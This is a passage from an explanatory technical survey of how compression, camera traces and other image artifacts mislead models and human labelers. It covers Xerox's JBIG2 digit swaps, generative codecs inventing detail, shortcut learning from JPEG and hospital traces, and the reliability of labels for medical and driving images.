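### How Xerox scanners replaced digits

The damage described so far removes or blurs information, but the Xerox scanners that Kriesel investigated in 2013 replaced it. Their software saved pages in JBIG2, a format for scanned text.

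An encoder cuts the page into small patches, usually one per character, and groups those that look alike. It stores one patch from each group and a list of where it belongs. Suppose a 6 and an 8 each fill 10 by 15 pixels and differ in only 8 of the 150 pixels, or about 5 percent. If the software treats patches as identical when they differ by less than 6 percent, it groups the two digits together and may print an 8 in both places. A limit of 3 percent would keep them apart, but uneven ink and scanner noise can make two printed 6s differ by more than that, so a strict limit saves less space.

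JBIG2 also has a safer method, which stores the difference between each character and the shared patch so that the decoder can restore the original. Kriesel concluded that Xerox's software had skipped this step. He could not inspect the code, but the false 8s had the same dent as real 8s in that typeface, which is strong evidence that the software had copied whole patches.

The copied digit was as sharp as the digits around it and in the same typeface, so neither a reader nor a text recognition program could tell from its appearance that it was wrong. On Kriesel's construction plan, 21.11 became 14.13, according to ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw*. Scanning the page again could reveal errors from one of Kriesel's machines, which made different mistakes each time, but not from the other, which repeated the same mistakes.

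Xerox first pointed to a notice about character substitution in its manuals and recommended a higher quality setting. HuffPost UK's *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel* carried a correction based on Xerox's statement that users had to change two settings before the problem could occur. Kriesel then reproduced the substitutions at the recommended quality and at a higher resolution than Xerox advised. Within days, Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old software bug that could affect every compression mode, and it later released patches that removed the pattern matching. In 2015, Germany's federal information security office banned JBIG2 for archiving, although the format can store a page without loss.

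### Why neural codecs invent content

Neural codecs can make similar substitutions in any part of a photograph. One network turns the picture into a short list of numbers, and another rebuilds a picture from them. In generative codecs, the second network is trained to produce realistic detail, even where the original detail can't be recovered from the numbers.

*PICD* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains why realism and accuracy can conflict. A perfectly realistic codec must produce each kind of detail as often as it occurs in real pictures. It can do this by choosing at random among the possible originals that fit the compressed file, weighted by likelihood.

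Suppose a file leaves a 60 percent chance that a letter was an "a" and a 40 percent chance that it was a "c". The decoder draws a sharp "a" 60 percent of the time and a sharp "c" otherwise, and its chance of being wrong is

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

Always drawing an "a" would reduce the chance of error to 40 percent, but decoded pictures would contain too few "c"s. A codec that minimizes pixel error would blend the two letters into a gray smudge, so a viewer could at least see that the letter was uncertain.

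Xu and colleagues tested this on screenshots. They ran a text recognition program on the original and decoded images, then scored each codec by dividing the text found in both by all the text found in either. On one set of screenshots, the generative codecs CDC and PerCo scored 0.16 and 0.06 lower than a neural codec that minimizes pixel error, while a third generative codec, MS-ILLM, scored 0.03 higher. On a second set, all three scored 0.04 to 0.11 lower.

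Their own codec reads the text before compression, stores it exactly, and uses it to guide the decoder. It scored 0.11 and 0.09 higher than the pixel-error codec on the two sets. However, in a test of its components, the full version scored only 0.46 out of 1, compared with 0.35 without the stored text. If the recognition program misreads a letter, the codec also stores the wrong letter.

### Semantic errors in photographs

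Hofer and Böhme inspected 552 images reconstructed by five neural codecs, looking for changes in meaning. Some errors weakened or removed small features, such as the glow of a car's brake lights, the cross on a church tower, and the people in a park. Others changed shapes. For example, arrows in a traffic light became plain round lights, which can change which way a driver may go. The errors usually affected small details and were hard to predict, while large objects against plain backgrounds were less vulnerable.

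The study shows that such errors occur in all five codecs, but it doesn't estimate how often. Hofer and Böhme were looking for examples, and what counts as a change of meaning depends partly on the viewer. They also asked ChatGPT to describe some pictures before and after compression. Its description of the church no longer mentioned the cross, but its description of a watch stayed the same even though the display had gone dark. Comparing descriptions can therefore miss details that changed.

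More recent codecs can produce realistic images from almost no information about the original. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates*, compressed pictures of 256 by 256 pixels to as little as 16 bits. Sixteen bits allow only 65,536 different files, so an enormous number of different photographs must compress to the same file. As the files shrank to this size, the content stayed almost as recognizable, as judged by a VLM, but the pictures matched their originals less and less.

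To measure the match, the VLM listed the contents of both pictures. Recall is the share of the original's contents that survived, and precision is the share of the reconstruction's contents that were really in the original. The two are combined as

F = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

If the original shows a dog, a ball, a fence and a tree, and the reconstruction shows a dog, a tree and a cat, recall is 2/4, precision is 2/3 and F is 0.57. The final score weights F at 0.6 and overall scene similarity at 0.4. Invented objects lower precision, so a codec can't score well just by producing an attractive picture. The judge can also make mistakes, such as overlooking a changed digit.

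Common quality scores are less suitable for detecting invented content. *HalluGen* (2025) studied the restoration of industrial photographs and brain scans and found that three standard measures rated sharp pictures with false details above slightly blurred but correct ones. But pixel-based scores don't always favor generative methods. The review *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression* (2026) reports that, at extremely small file sizes, generative codecs produce highly realistic pictures but do clearly worse than JPEG on PSNR, a pixel-based score.

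Generative codecs can still be the better choice for a model when files have to be very small. *Diff-ICMH* (2025) compared a network's internal responses to original and compressed pictures. Codecs that minimize pixel error changed the early layers less, but a generative codec changed the deeper layers less, which matter more for recognizing objects. In the VLM tests by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, Qwen-Chat-7B scored 327 on reading text in images compressed with RDEIC, a diffusion-based codec, slightly more than the 311 it scored with JPEG, even though the RDEIC files were less than a fifth of the size.

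That paper also concludes that generative codecs handle text poorly, but its summary figures make these codecs look worse than they would at equal file sizes. The figures average each codec's losses over a different range of sizes, and RDEIC's files were much smaller than most of ELIC's. At nearly equal size, ELIC scored 336 and RDEIC 327. The totals also don't distinguish wrong answers caused by an unreadable word from those caused by a sharp but incorrect one.

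### Faces and skin color

Compression can affect images of some people more than others. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) trained nine neural codecs on faces and tested them on faces of people labeled African, Asian, Caucasian or Indian. At small file sizes, the codecs made many African faces look lighter. PSNR and another common quality score were almost the same for all four groups and did not reveal the change.

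Qiu and colleagues therefore used classifiers trained to identify features such as skin type and eye shape. For skin type, accuracy fell sharply for African faces but stayed fairly stable for the other groups. The classifiers caused part of this drop, because blurring an uncompressed picture could also make them predict a lighter skin type. To check that the faces had changed, the team asked people to label originals and heavily compressed versions from one of the codecs. People's accuracy for African faces fell by 32 percent, a smaller drop than the classifier's but enough to confirm that the codec had changed the apparent skin color.

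Balancing the training data by race helped with one dataset but not another. Even a codec trained only on African faces made some of them lighter, possibly because it favored the most common skin tones within the group. Training only on people with the darkest skin type reduced the problem further, but using a separate model for each skin type requires identifying the person's skin type beforehand.

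Face recognition can still work on very small image files. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compressed faces with JPEG AI to about 980 bytes and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a system wrongly rejects matching faces as often as it wrongly accepts different ones. The best setting had an equal error rate of 0.11 percent on 500 face crops. However, the error rate can be much higher for a smaller group even when the average is low, and a system can match a face correctly even if its skin color has changed.

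### Training on compressed images and removing artifacts

Training can help only if the compressed image still contains the information a model needs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tried to separate lost information from the model's failure to adapt by fine-tuning a VLM on compressed images. They attributed the part of the accuracy drop that fine-tuning recovered to failure to adapt, and the rest to lost information. The first part corresponds to covariate shift, since the image still contains enough information to answer correctly.

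| JPEG test | Original images | Compressed | Compressed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object test | 86.2 | 49.9 | 79.4 |
| General questions | 73.8 | 60.6 | 64.3 |

Fine-tuning recovered 81 percent of the loss on the object test but 28 percent on the general questions. The remaining loss is an upper limit on the loss caused by missing information, because better training might recover more. The paper's results suggest that it can, since a second method raised the score for general questions on JPEG images by an average of 12.9 points, compared with 3.7 for fine-tuning. However, the two figures may not cover the same model version and quality levels.

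That second method changes only the visual encoder. During training on more than 110,000 images, the encoder receives a compressed image and learns to produce the embedding that the original encoder produced for the uncompressed version. It also receives the codec type and compression level. On the object test, the method gained an average of 12.6 points for JPEG but only 3.4 for ELIC and 3.5 for MS-ILLM.

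The gains carried over to some codecs outside the training set, but for one diffusion-based codec the scores fell slightly on three of six tests. An encoder without information about the codec and compression level still gained 11.9 points for JPEG on the object test, but it could lower accuracy on mildly compressed images, possibly because it had learned to correct severe damage that wasn't there. This would be a problem in ordinary use, where most images have only mild damage and their compression history is often unknown.

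Another option is to remove artifacts from the image before the next step. In the tests of JPEG AI conversion, removing JPEG artifacts with a separate network made the process about 29 times slower than compression alone. *Artifact Filtering versus Artifact-Compensated Training in JPEG to JPEG AI Recompression* therefore also trained the codec to compensate for the artifacts, which avoids the extra network.

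Removing artifacts can also introduce false detail, because a restoration network has to estimate the missing detail. People may not reliably find these errors. When two experts marked invented areas in 50 restored images for *HalluGen*, their agreement was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) cites evidence that detectors of synthetic images can classify real photographs as fake after JPEG AI compression.

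## Camera and compression traces as misleading cues

Cameras and image software also leave traces that people can't see. A photograph saved as a JPEG at quality 95 usually looks the same as one saved at 75, but the pixel values differ in regular ways that a model can learn to recognize. If one of these traces often occurs with a particular label in the training data, the model uses it to predict that label, which researchers call shortcut learning. The model then makes mistakes on images where the trace and the label no longer occur together.

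### Cats at quality 95, dogs at quality 75

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 cat pictures from one website and 1,000 dog pictures from another. The cat site saved 90 percent of its pictures at JPEG quality 95 and the rest at 75, and the dog site did the reverse. The pictures are small and blurry, so the animal's shape indicates the right label only 80 percent of the time at either quality.

Shape then indicates the correct label with odds of 4 to 1, and JPEG quality does so with odds of 9 to 1. When the two disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 in favor of the label indicated by JPEG quality. The most accurate classifier for this training set therefore always predicts the label indicated by JPEG quality.

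| Pictures in use | Accuracy when following JPEG quality | Accuracy when following shape |
|---|---|---|
| Same two websites | 90% | 80% |
| Quality unrelated to the animal | 50% | 80% |
| Qualities swapped | 10% | 80% |

Test pictures from the same two websites would not reveal the problem, because they favor the classifier that fails elsewhere.

This is not covariate shift, because P(Y|X) changes. On the two websites, a picture with a catlike shape and quality 75 has a 4 / (4 + 9), or 31 percent, chance of being a cat, compared with 80 percent where quality is unrelated to the animal. Weighting the exceptions can still help. If each of the 100 cats at quality 75 and the 100 dogs at quality 95 counts nine times, quality no longer predicts the label. This would not work if every cat had quality 95 and every dog had quality 75, because there would be no exceptions to weight.

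With clearer pictures, shape might give the right answer 99 percent of the time and outweigh the trace. Real models may still rely on the trace more than this calculation suggests. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to rely on simple cues even when more complex ones are more informative.

### What 47 visual encoders retain

Ramos and colleagues tested whether traces of the camera and of image processing remain in the embeddings of 47 visual encoders. Some encoders were trained on labeled images (supervised), some by matching altered versions of the same image (self-supervised), and some by matching images with their captions (contrastive vision-language encoders, such as OpenAI's CLIP).

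Researchers processed each photograph in a randomly chosen way and trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from the encoder's embedding alone. A linear classifier only computes weighted sums, so it succeeds only if the information is easy to read from the embedding. For some contrastive vision-language encoders, it identified the JPEG setting, the amount of sharpening and the amount of resizing with more than 80 percent accuracy, compared with 17, 33 and 33 percent for guessing. The six JPEG settings combined qualities of 75, 85 and 95 with two kinds of chroma subsampling, differences that few people would notice.

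Camera settings are harder to test because they depend on the subject. Bird photographers use long lenses, for example, so a classifier could infer the lens from the bird. Ramos and colleagues therefore hid the central 95 percent of each picture, which made the subject nearly impossible to recognize. (In the revised paper, they describe this as equivalent to the 90 percent in the conference version, which handled cropping differently.) From the remaining border, the classifier identified which of nine manufacturers made the camera with more than 20 percent accuracy for every contrastive vision-language encoder and more than 30 percent for some, compared with 11 percent for guessing. No photographer appeared in both the training and test pictures, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognizing a photographer's style.

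### Five nearest-neighbor tests

An encoder can retain a trace without letting it affect any answer. To measure the effect on recognition, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbor classifier, which finds the training images with the most similar embeddings and adopts their label. They compared five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Processing of training images with the correct label | Processing of training images with other labels |
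|---|---|---|
| All-same | Same as the test image | Same as the test image |
| All-diff | Different | Different |
| Uniform | Random | Random |
| Pos-same | Same as the test image | Different |
| Neg-same | Different | Same as the test image |

Suppose a test image of a cat has a content similarity of 0.80 to the closest cat image and 0.75 to the closest dog image, and matching processing adds 0.10. The cat image is more similar when both images match the test image's processing (all-same, 0.90 to 0.85) and when neither does (all-diff, 0.80 to 0.75). When only the dog image matches (neg-same), the dog image is more similar, by 0.85 to 0.80.

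The results fit this pattern. The all-diff and uniform settings usually lowered accuracy only slightly, while pos-same and neg-same changed it substantially for some encoders. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, and the interpolation method hardly mattered. Robustness studies commonly train on one kind of image and test on another, which is similar to all-diff, so they can miss this sensitivity.

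Pos-same and neg-same are artificial, however. The team built a separate training set for every test image and used the correct answer to decide how to process each training image. No ordinary photo collection is arranged like that. The paper argues that similar conditions could still arise for a particular image. The experiment shows how strongly traces can affect an encoder, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

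### The same subject from two cameras

The team's 730 pairs of smartphone and digital-camera photographs provide a more natural test, because nobody processed them to create the effect. The encoder receives one photograph, the query, and has to find its partner among photographs of other subjects. These other photographs come from the same type of camera as the query in one version of the test, and from the same type as the partner in the other.

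Every encoder did better when the distractors came from the other type of camera. A model that ranked the right photograph first almost every time in that case could do so less than 85 percent of the time when the distractors shared the query's camera type. Contrastive vision-language encoders again showed the largest differences.

The photographs are real, but the collection is unusually one-sided, since every distractor comes from the same type of camera as the query and the correct answer always comes from a different type. A mixed photo library would probably cause fewer errors. The cameras were also made years apart, and their photos may have differed visibly in color, noise or sharpness, so the test measures sensitivity to camera type but not how much of that sensitivity comes from traces people can't see.

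### Why contrastive vision-language encoders are more sensitive

Ramos and colleagues suspected the cause was a lack of strong augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images. Self-supervised training often blurs pictures, shifts their colors or turns them gray, and the encoder has to learn to match altered versions of the same picture. These changes make faint camera and compression traces unreliable for matching. Contrastive vision-language training usually changes the images much less.

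To test whether augmentation reduces these traces, researchers trained a CLIP-style encoder with and without color changes, grayscale conversion and blur, both from scratch and starting from an existing model. With the augmentations, a classifier was much worse at identifying the processing, and the processing affected recognition much less. The effect on camera traces was smaller and less consistent. This is good evidence that augmentation matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, another contrastive vision-language encoder, retains less information about JPEG settings even though it was trained without heavy augmentation.

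Traces can also correlate with labels in the training data. Stojnić and colleagues found that photos with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photos with captions about plots of land. In ImageNet, JPEG settings are weakly related to the labels, with an association of 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then deliberately strengthened the link between JPEG settings and labels, as in the cat and dog example. They assigned each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes one of 22 JPEG settings and varied the share of images that followed the assignment. As this share rose, the trained models relied more on JPEG traces. With a strong link, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images that had the same link. A weak link caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The models also became better at identifying resizing and camera make, which the team had not linked to the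 labels, so the models seem to have become more sensitive to faint pixel patterns in general.

Stojnić and colleagues tested two remedies on ResNet-50 models trained on the original ImageNet. One was extra augmentation. The other was a linear layer, added after training, that alters the embedding until a classifier can no longer identify the JPEG setting. The gaps below are differences between the favorable and unfavorable arrangements, in percentage points:

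| Model | JPEG setting identified | JPEG gap | Camera gap | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Extra augmentation | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Added layer | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

The remedies may not be worth using for this model. Together they removed most of a 2.7-point gap that appears only in an artificial test, but they lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points. The added layer looks more useful for the contrastive vision-language encoders, which are more sensitive to begin with. It reduced their sensitivity and left their accuracy about the same or slightly higher.

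### Detectors of AI-generated images

A detector of AI-generated images often has to rely on faint pixel patterns that an animal classifier can ignore, because a convincing fake may differ from a photograph in little else. This makes such detectors especially likely to learn camera or compression traces instead of traces of AI generation.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found this problem in GenImage, a dataset of more than a million real photographs and about as many generated images. The photographs were JPEGs, mostly at quality 96, while the generated images were PNGs, a format that loses no detail. When the team compressed the generated test images at quality 95, ResNet-50 detectors classified many of them as real, and accuracy averaged 53.9 percent, barely better than guessing.

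That result alone does not prove that the detectors had learned to recognize JPEGs, since compression could also have destroyed the traces of generation. The team therefore tested real photographs of faces stored as PNGs, which contain no such traces. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney correctly classified 80.45 percent of them as real before compression, 94.84 percent after JPEG compression at quality 95, and 100 percent at quality 60. JPEG compression itself made the detector more likely to classify a photograph as real.

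Image size was another cue. Each generator produced images of one fixed size, from 128 by 128 to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels depending on the generator, while the photographs varied in size. Detectors made more mistakes on real photographs that were close in size to the generated images in their training set. Resizing every input to 224 by 224 pixels does not remove this cue, because shrinking a picture from 450 pixels leaves different traces than shrinking it from 256.

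Grommelt and colleagues then trained new detectors on photographs saved at quality 96 and generated images compressed to match. Accuracy on test images compressed at quality 95 rose from 53.9 to 67.2 percent. At quality 60 it rose only from 50.6 to 55.1 percent, so strong compression remained a problem even without the misleading cue. When they also matched image sizes, average accuracy across GenImage's eight generators rose from 71.7 to 82.7 percent, with less than a quarter of the training images.

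All of GenImage's generated images were PNGs, so a detector that had only learned to recognize JPEGs should have done well on every generator, but the original detectors did not. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that generators trained on JPEGs imitate compression artifacts. The detectors may have learned to tell real compression artifacts from one generator's imitations, and that skill would work less well on another generator's images. In any case, the detectors learned compression and size only in part.

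Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, showed that the direction of the error depends on the training data. They trained three detectors on 800 real and 800 generated images, then measured how compressing test images changed the predicted probability that an image was generated:

| Compressed images in training | Average change for real images | Average change for generated images |
|---|---|---|
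| Both kinds, at random qualities | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only the real ones | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only the generated ones | +0.62 | +0.25 |

Ricker and colleagues tested six published detectors and found that the same image-processing operation made images look real to one detector and generated to another. None of the six was completely free of this bias. The researchers distinguish it from a lack of robustness, where compression removes useful evidence and moves scores for both real and generated images toward 0.5. Accuracy alone can hide the difference. For example, compression moved AIDE's scores toward "real", but its average accuracy on one dataset improved.

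### Later datasets and detectors

Many researchers now correct for the different image formats in GenImage before using it. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) describes compressing all of GenImage's generated images at quality 96 as established practice. This correction can change conclusions about robustness. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that strong compression seemed to improve one detector on the original files, and traced this effect to the different formats. Correcting the formats changed that trend but not the ranking of the detectors.

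Recompression does not make the two groups identical, because a photograph that was already a JPEG has then been compressed twice. Grommelt and colleagues point out that random compression during training has the same weakness.

Another approach is to make each fake from a real photograph. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) used the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 to regenerate 51,517 photographs with the same content. Their detector, B-Free, reached 89.3 percent accuracy on a corrected version of GenImage, compared with 79.0 percent for the best of 15 older detectors.

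Matching the content explains only part of B-Free's success. In a separate comparison on recent generators and social media images, a detector trained on fakes made from text descriptions averaged 61.9 percent. Using regenerated photographs instead raised the average to 81.4 percent, and adding edited objects and other augmentations raised it to 96.4 percent. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) warns that a single reconstruction method covers only some of the artifacts that other generators leave.

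Guillaro and colleagues trace the format problem back to at least 2013, when researchers found it in a dataset of manipulated photographs, but new datasets still have it. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that in one test collection, all the real images share one JPEG quantization table and all the generated ones share another, so a program could separate them by their tables without examining any pixels.

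Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, found that width almost perfectly separates real from generated images in Chameleon, a benchmark of images from the web. All 14,863 real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, but only one of the 11,170 generated images is. Pandey then made a version with matching sizes and compared it with a control that had the same extra resizing and compression. Removing the size cue lowered most detectors' scores by 0 to 4 points, and one detector did slightly better without it. The extra processing lowered scores by 5 to 11 points. The tested detectors resize or crop every image to a fixed square, which hides most of the size difference. A shortcut in a dataset therefore does not prove that a particular model uses it.

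### Hospital traces in chest X-rays

In medicine, a trace can reveal which hospital took an image, and some hospitals have far more patients with a given disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A model trained to identify the source was right for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from each.

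The study measured pneumonia detection by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave 0.861. The score is this high because about 91 percent of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80 percent of the other X-rays came from NIH. If we pair a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without it, the hospital gives the right order in 73 percent of pairs. In another 25 percent, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right, for a total of about 0.86.

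A model trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone, where it could not use the hospital as a cue. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University's network, but that figure is uncertain (95 percent confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

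The strongest evidence comes from a controlled experiment by Zech and colleagues, who selected equal numbers of patients from Mount Sinai and NIH and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. A model trained with pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other did better on new X-rays from those two hospitals than a model trained with equal rates, but it did not keep that advantage on X-rays from Indiana.

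The study's results can't show how much of the hospital trace came from the scanner, because labels marking left and right on the X-rays also helped to identify the hospital, and the patients differed, with an average age of 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at NIH. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* found a similar problem with COVID-19. Its models still used differences between data sources after the team had cropped the images to the lungs. One proposed explanation is that a hospital might reserve a particular X-ray machine for its COVID-19 ward, so a model could learn the machine's signature instead of the disease, but the team did not test this directly.

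## How artifacts mislead human labelers

Artifacts can also make the labels wrong, because most labels come from people who see only the finished picture, with the same ghosts, duplicates and false digits that the model receives.

### Labels for the scene, the picture or neither

When a stitched panorama shows one pedestrian twice, a labeler can label the scene, label the picture or mark the image as invalid.

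| Label | Suitable use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Scene: one person | Counting, measuring, driving | The labeler needs information from outside the picture |
| Picture: two people | Photo search, captions | Anyone who relies on the count gets a false one |
| Invalid | Training a model to decline to answer | Test scores leave out the failures |

Scene labels are the right choice for a system that acts on the world, but a model can learn them only if something in the picture reveals the duplicate. The mirrors in the Coates photograph did, but most stitched pictures have no such clue. If the instructions don't specify whether to label the scene or the picture, some labelers will write "one" and others "two" for the same kind of image, and the model will learn from contradictory labels.

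Marking damaged images as invalid and leaving them out of a test can make a model look better than it is. If 5 percent of images are damaged, a model that gets 90 percent of clean images right and fails on every damaged one has an accuracy of 85.5 percent in use, but 90 percent on a test without the damaged images. Marking only the unclear part of an image is less wasteful because the rest still counts normally. *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020) does this for night photographs.

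Even when every picture is labeled correctly, adding up the labels can give the wrong count for a scene, as with the Street View trees. In the drone simulations in *On the move*, a single moving animal was counted 3.2 times on average when neighboring photographs overlapped by 60 percent, and 1.1 times when they didn't overlap.

### Why careful labelers make mistakes

Labelers sometimes can't tell what a photograph shows from the image alone. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) measured how often this happens in 4,006 driving photographs taken in fog, rain, snow or darkness. Annotators first left blank every pixel they could not confidently assign to a class such as road or person. They then used a clear daytime photograph of the same place and the video around the original frame to fill in what they could and correct their mistakes. In most of the 19 classes, more than 5 percent of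 the labeled pixels changed at this second stage. Weather rather than the camera caused much of the difficulty, but the method would work equally well for blur or clipped highlights. BDD100K, another driving dataset, used the same labeling process for bad conditions as for good ones, and Sakaridis and colleagues report severe errors in its labels.

In other cases the information is in the file but hard to see. *Inter- and Intra-Observer Concordance of Cyberpathology in Twenty-Five Cases* reports that one participant mistook a cancer for a viral infection in a poor-quality image. Three months later, the participant diagnosed it correctly from the same files after someone had adjusted their contrast and brightness. This was one case out of 25, and seeing it a second time may also have helped.

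Artifacts that resemble real objects are harder to guard against, because the labeler has no reason to hesitate. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied photographs of the retina, which doctors check for damage from diabetes. An early sign is the microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that looks like a small red dot. Dust specks and marks on the lens can look much the same. The study compared the majority vote of three ophthalmologists with the consensus that three retina specialists reached by discussion. The two disagreed on 193 of 1,958 photographs, and a reviewer attributed 20 percent of these disagreements, or about 39, to artifacts.

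A labeler and a model may also receive different copies of the same image. The doctors in that study graded full-resolution photographs, but an earlier model had received copies of 299 by 299 pixels, in which a microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less. Some of its training labels therefore probably depended on details that were barely present in its input. The labeler can also receive less detail than the model, as when a labeling website shows a small preview. A faint ghost that looks like a second pedestrian may be clear in the model's full-size file but invisible in the preview, so the labeler cannot mark it.

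Finally, a single frame may lack context that video would provide. For example, a labeler may record a flickering red light as off even though the frames before and after show it lit.

### Reader studies in medicine

Much of the direct evidence comes from doctors working with compressed images, but many of the studies record whether an image looks acceptable instead of counting mistakes. Flint (2012), in *Determining optimal medical image compression*, asked physicians to find the point at which JPEG compression made CT, MRI and X-ray images clinically unsafe. Their average answer was a quality setting of 23. They could not reliably tell compressed images from originals at any setting between 50 and 95, so a labeler would probably not notice receiving a differently compressed copy. *Quantitative Assessment of the Effects of Compression on Deep Learning* asked three pathologists for the strongest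 compression at which they would feel comfortable finding or outlining cells and tumors. Each judged a different task, so a stricter answer could reflect a harder task or a more cautious pathologist.

How good an image looks to labelers can be a poor guide to how accurately they label it. In *Influence of study design on digital pathology image quality evaluation* (2017), Platiša, Van Brantegem and colleagues had six veterinary pathologists mark signs of viral infection in tissue images, some of them blurred, noisy or saved as JPEGs at quality 50, and also rate how good the images looked. The types of damage did not always rank in the same order by rating as by performance on the marking task. Ratings that the pathologists gave while looking for infections did correlate with their performance, perhaps because they were then attending to the details that mattered. The study was small, and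 Platiša and colleagues call it preliminary.

The gap between appearance and accuracy may be larger when software reconstructs missing detail. van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, used a neural network to rebuild scans from a third or a sixth of the usual measurements. Eight radiologists then rated the scans and looked for cancer:

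| Measurements used | Sharpness (1 to 4) | Overall quality (1 to 4) | Cancer detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.85 | 2.74 | 0.86 |
| One third | 3.03 | 2.84 | 0.82 |
| One sixth | 2.94 | 2.81 | 0.80 |

The reconstructed scans looked at least as good as the originals, but detection seemed to get worse. The drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but only 25 of the 120 patients had clinically significant cancer, so the study could easily have missed a real drop. The radiologists also agreed less on the fastest scans. When they could consult a second, unaccelerated type of scan, the decline was smaller, from 0.88 to 0.85.

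Compression limits that are safe for doctors may not be safe for models. *Breaking Barriers in Emerging Biomedical Applications* describes a Canadian standard that bases its limits on a study with 100 readers and explicitly excludes computer-aided diagnosis.

### Requirements based on human tolerance

Human performance can also define how much image damage a model should withstand. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed that if a change to an image doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect a model's either. To find how much change people tolerate, they showed about 2,000 people original and altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether there was a car. They tested eight alterations, including JPEG compression, blur and noise. Five people judged each image, which gave 40,000 answers each for the altered and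 original images.

The team measured the size of each alteration as

visual change = 1 − VIF

where VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. A visual change of 0 means no visible loss, and 1 means that nothing recognizable is left. The tolerated range ends where people's performance drops by a statistically significant amount:

| Alteration | Limit for correct answers | Limit for unchanged answers |
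|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Color jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The two limits for contrast show that average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. The limits apply only to similar images; on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller, the JPEG limit was 0.60.

None of the 13 models tested met the requirements, but the rule was so strict that failing it is weak evidence against some of them. A model had to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no less accurate on altered images. ResNet-50's accuracy on noisy images fell only from 99.53 to 99.08 percent, but the allowance for sampling error was about one percentage point, so the model would have needed more than 100 percent accuracy to pass. The results for JPEG compression on CIFAR-10 are more worrying, because the models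 lost between 2.1 and 5.9 percentage points of accuracy within the range of compression that people tolerated.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) also compared people with models in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, using 7,718 participants, 16 categories and 14 image alterations, mostly kinds of noise, blur and color change. They plotted accuracy against visual change and calculated the share of the area under the human curve that also lay under the model's curve. If the area under the human curve is 0.80 and the part of it above the model's curve is 0.10, the model's index is 1 − 0.10 / 0.80, or 0.875. No model matched people over the whole range, although newer models may have closed some of the gap.

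These limits don't carry over to ghosts, seams or rolling-shutter distortion. Shen and colleagues point out that VIF suits only pixel-level damage and that geometric changes need a different measure. VIF would also miss a small visual change that alters meaning. If a scanner turns one 6 into an 8, the page keeps almost all of its visual information, so the visual change is close to zero, well within the tolerated range, but every reader gets the wrong number.

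Another weakness of using people as the standard is that a model isn't required to get an image right if a duplicated pedestrian fools people. That may be acceptable for a photo library, but a car with video and other sensors should be able to do better than a person who sees one picture for a fifth of a second.

### Ghosts and seams

There is little direct evidence on how stitching and HDR merging affect labelers. The best evidence comes from the caribou mosaics of Lenzi and colleagues, which an expert and five less experienced observers labeled. In the mosaic with the most ghosts, the observers marked on average 10 fewer adults and 21 more ghosts than the expert, but their total, including calves, was only about 10 percent higher. The observers and the expert mostly agreed that something was there but not on whether it was an intact animal. On average, the observers labeled as ghosts six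 of the animals that the expert labeled as adults.

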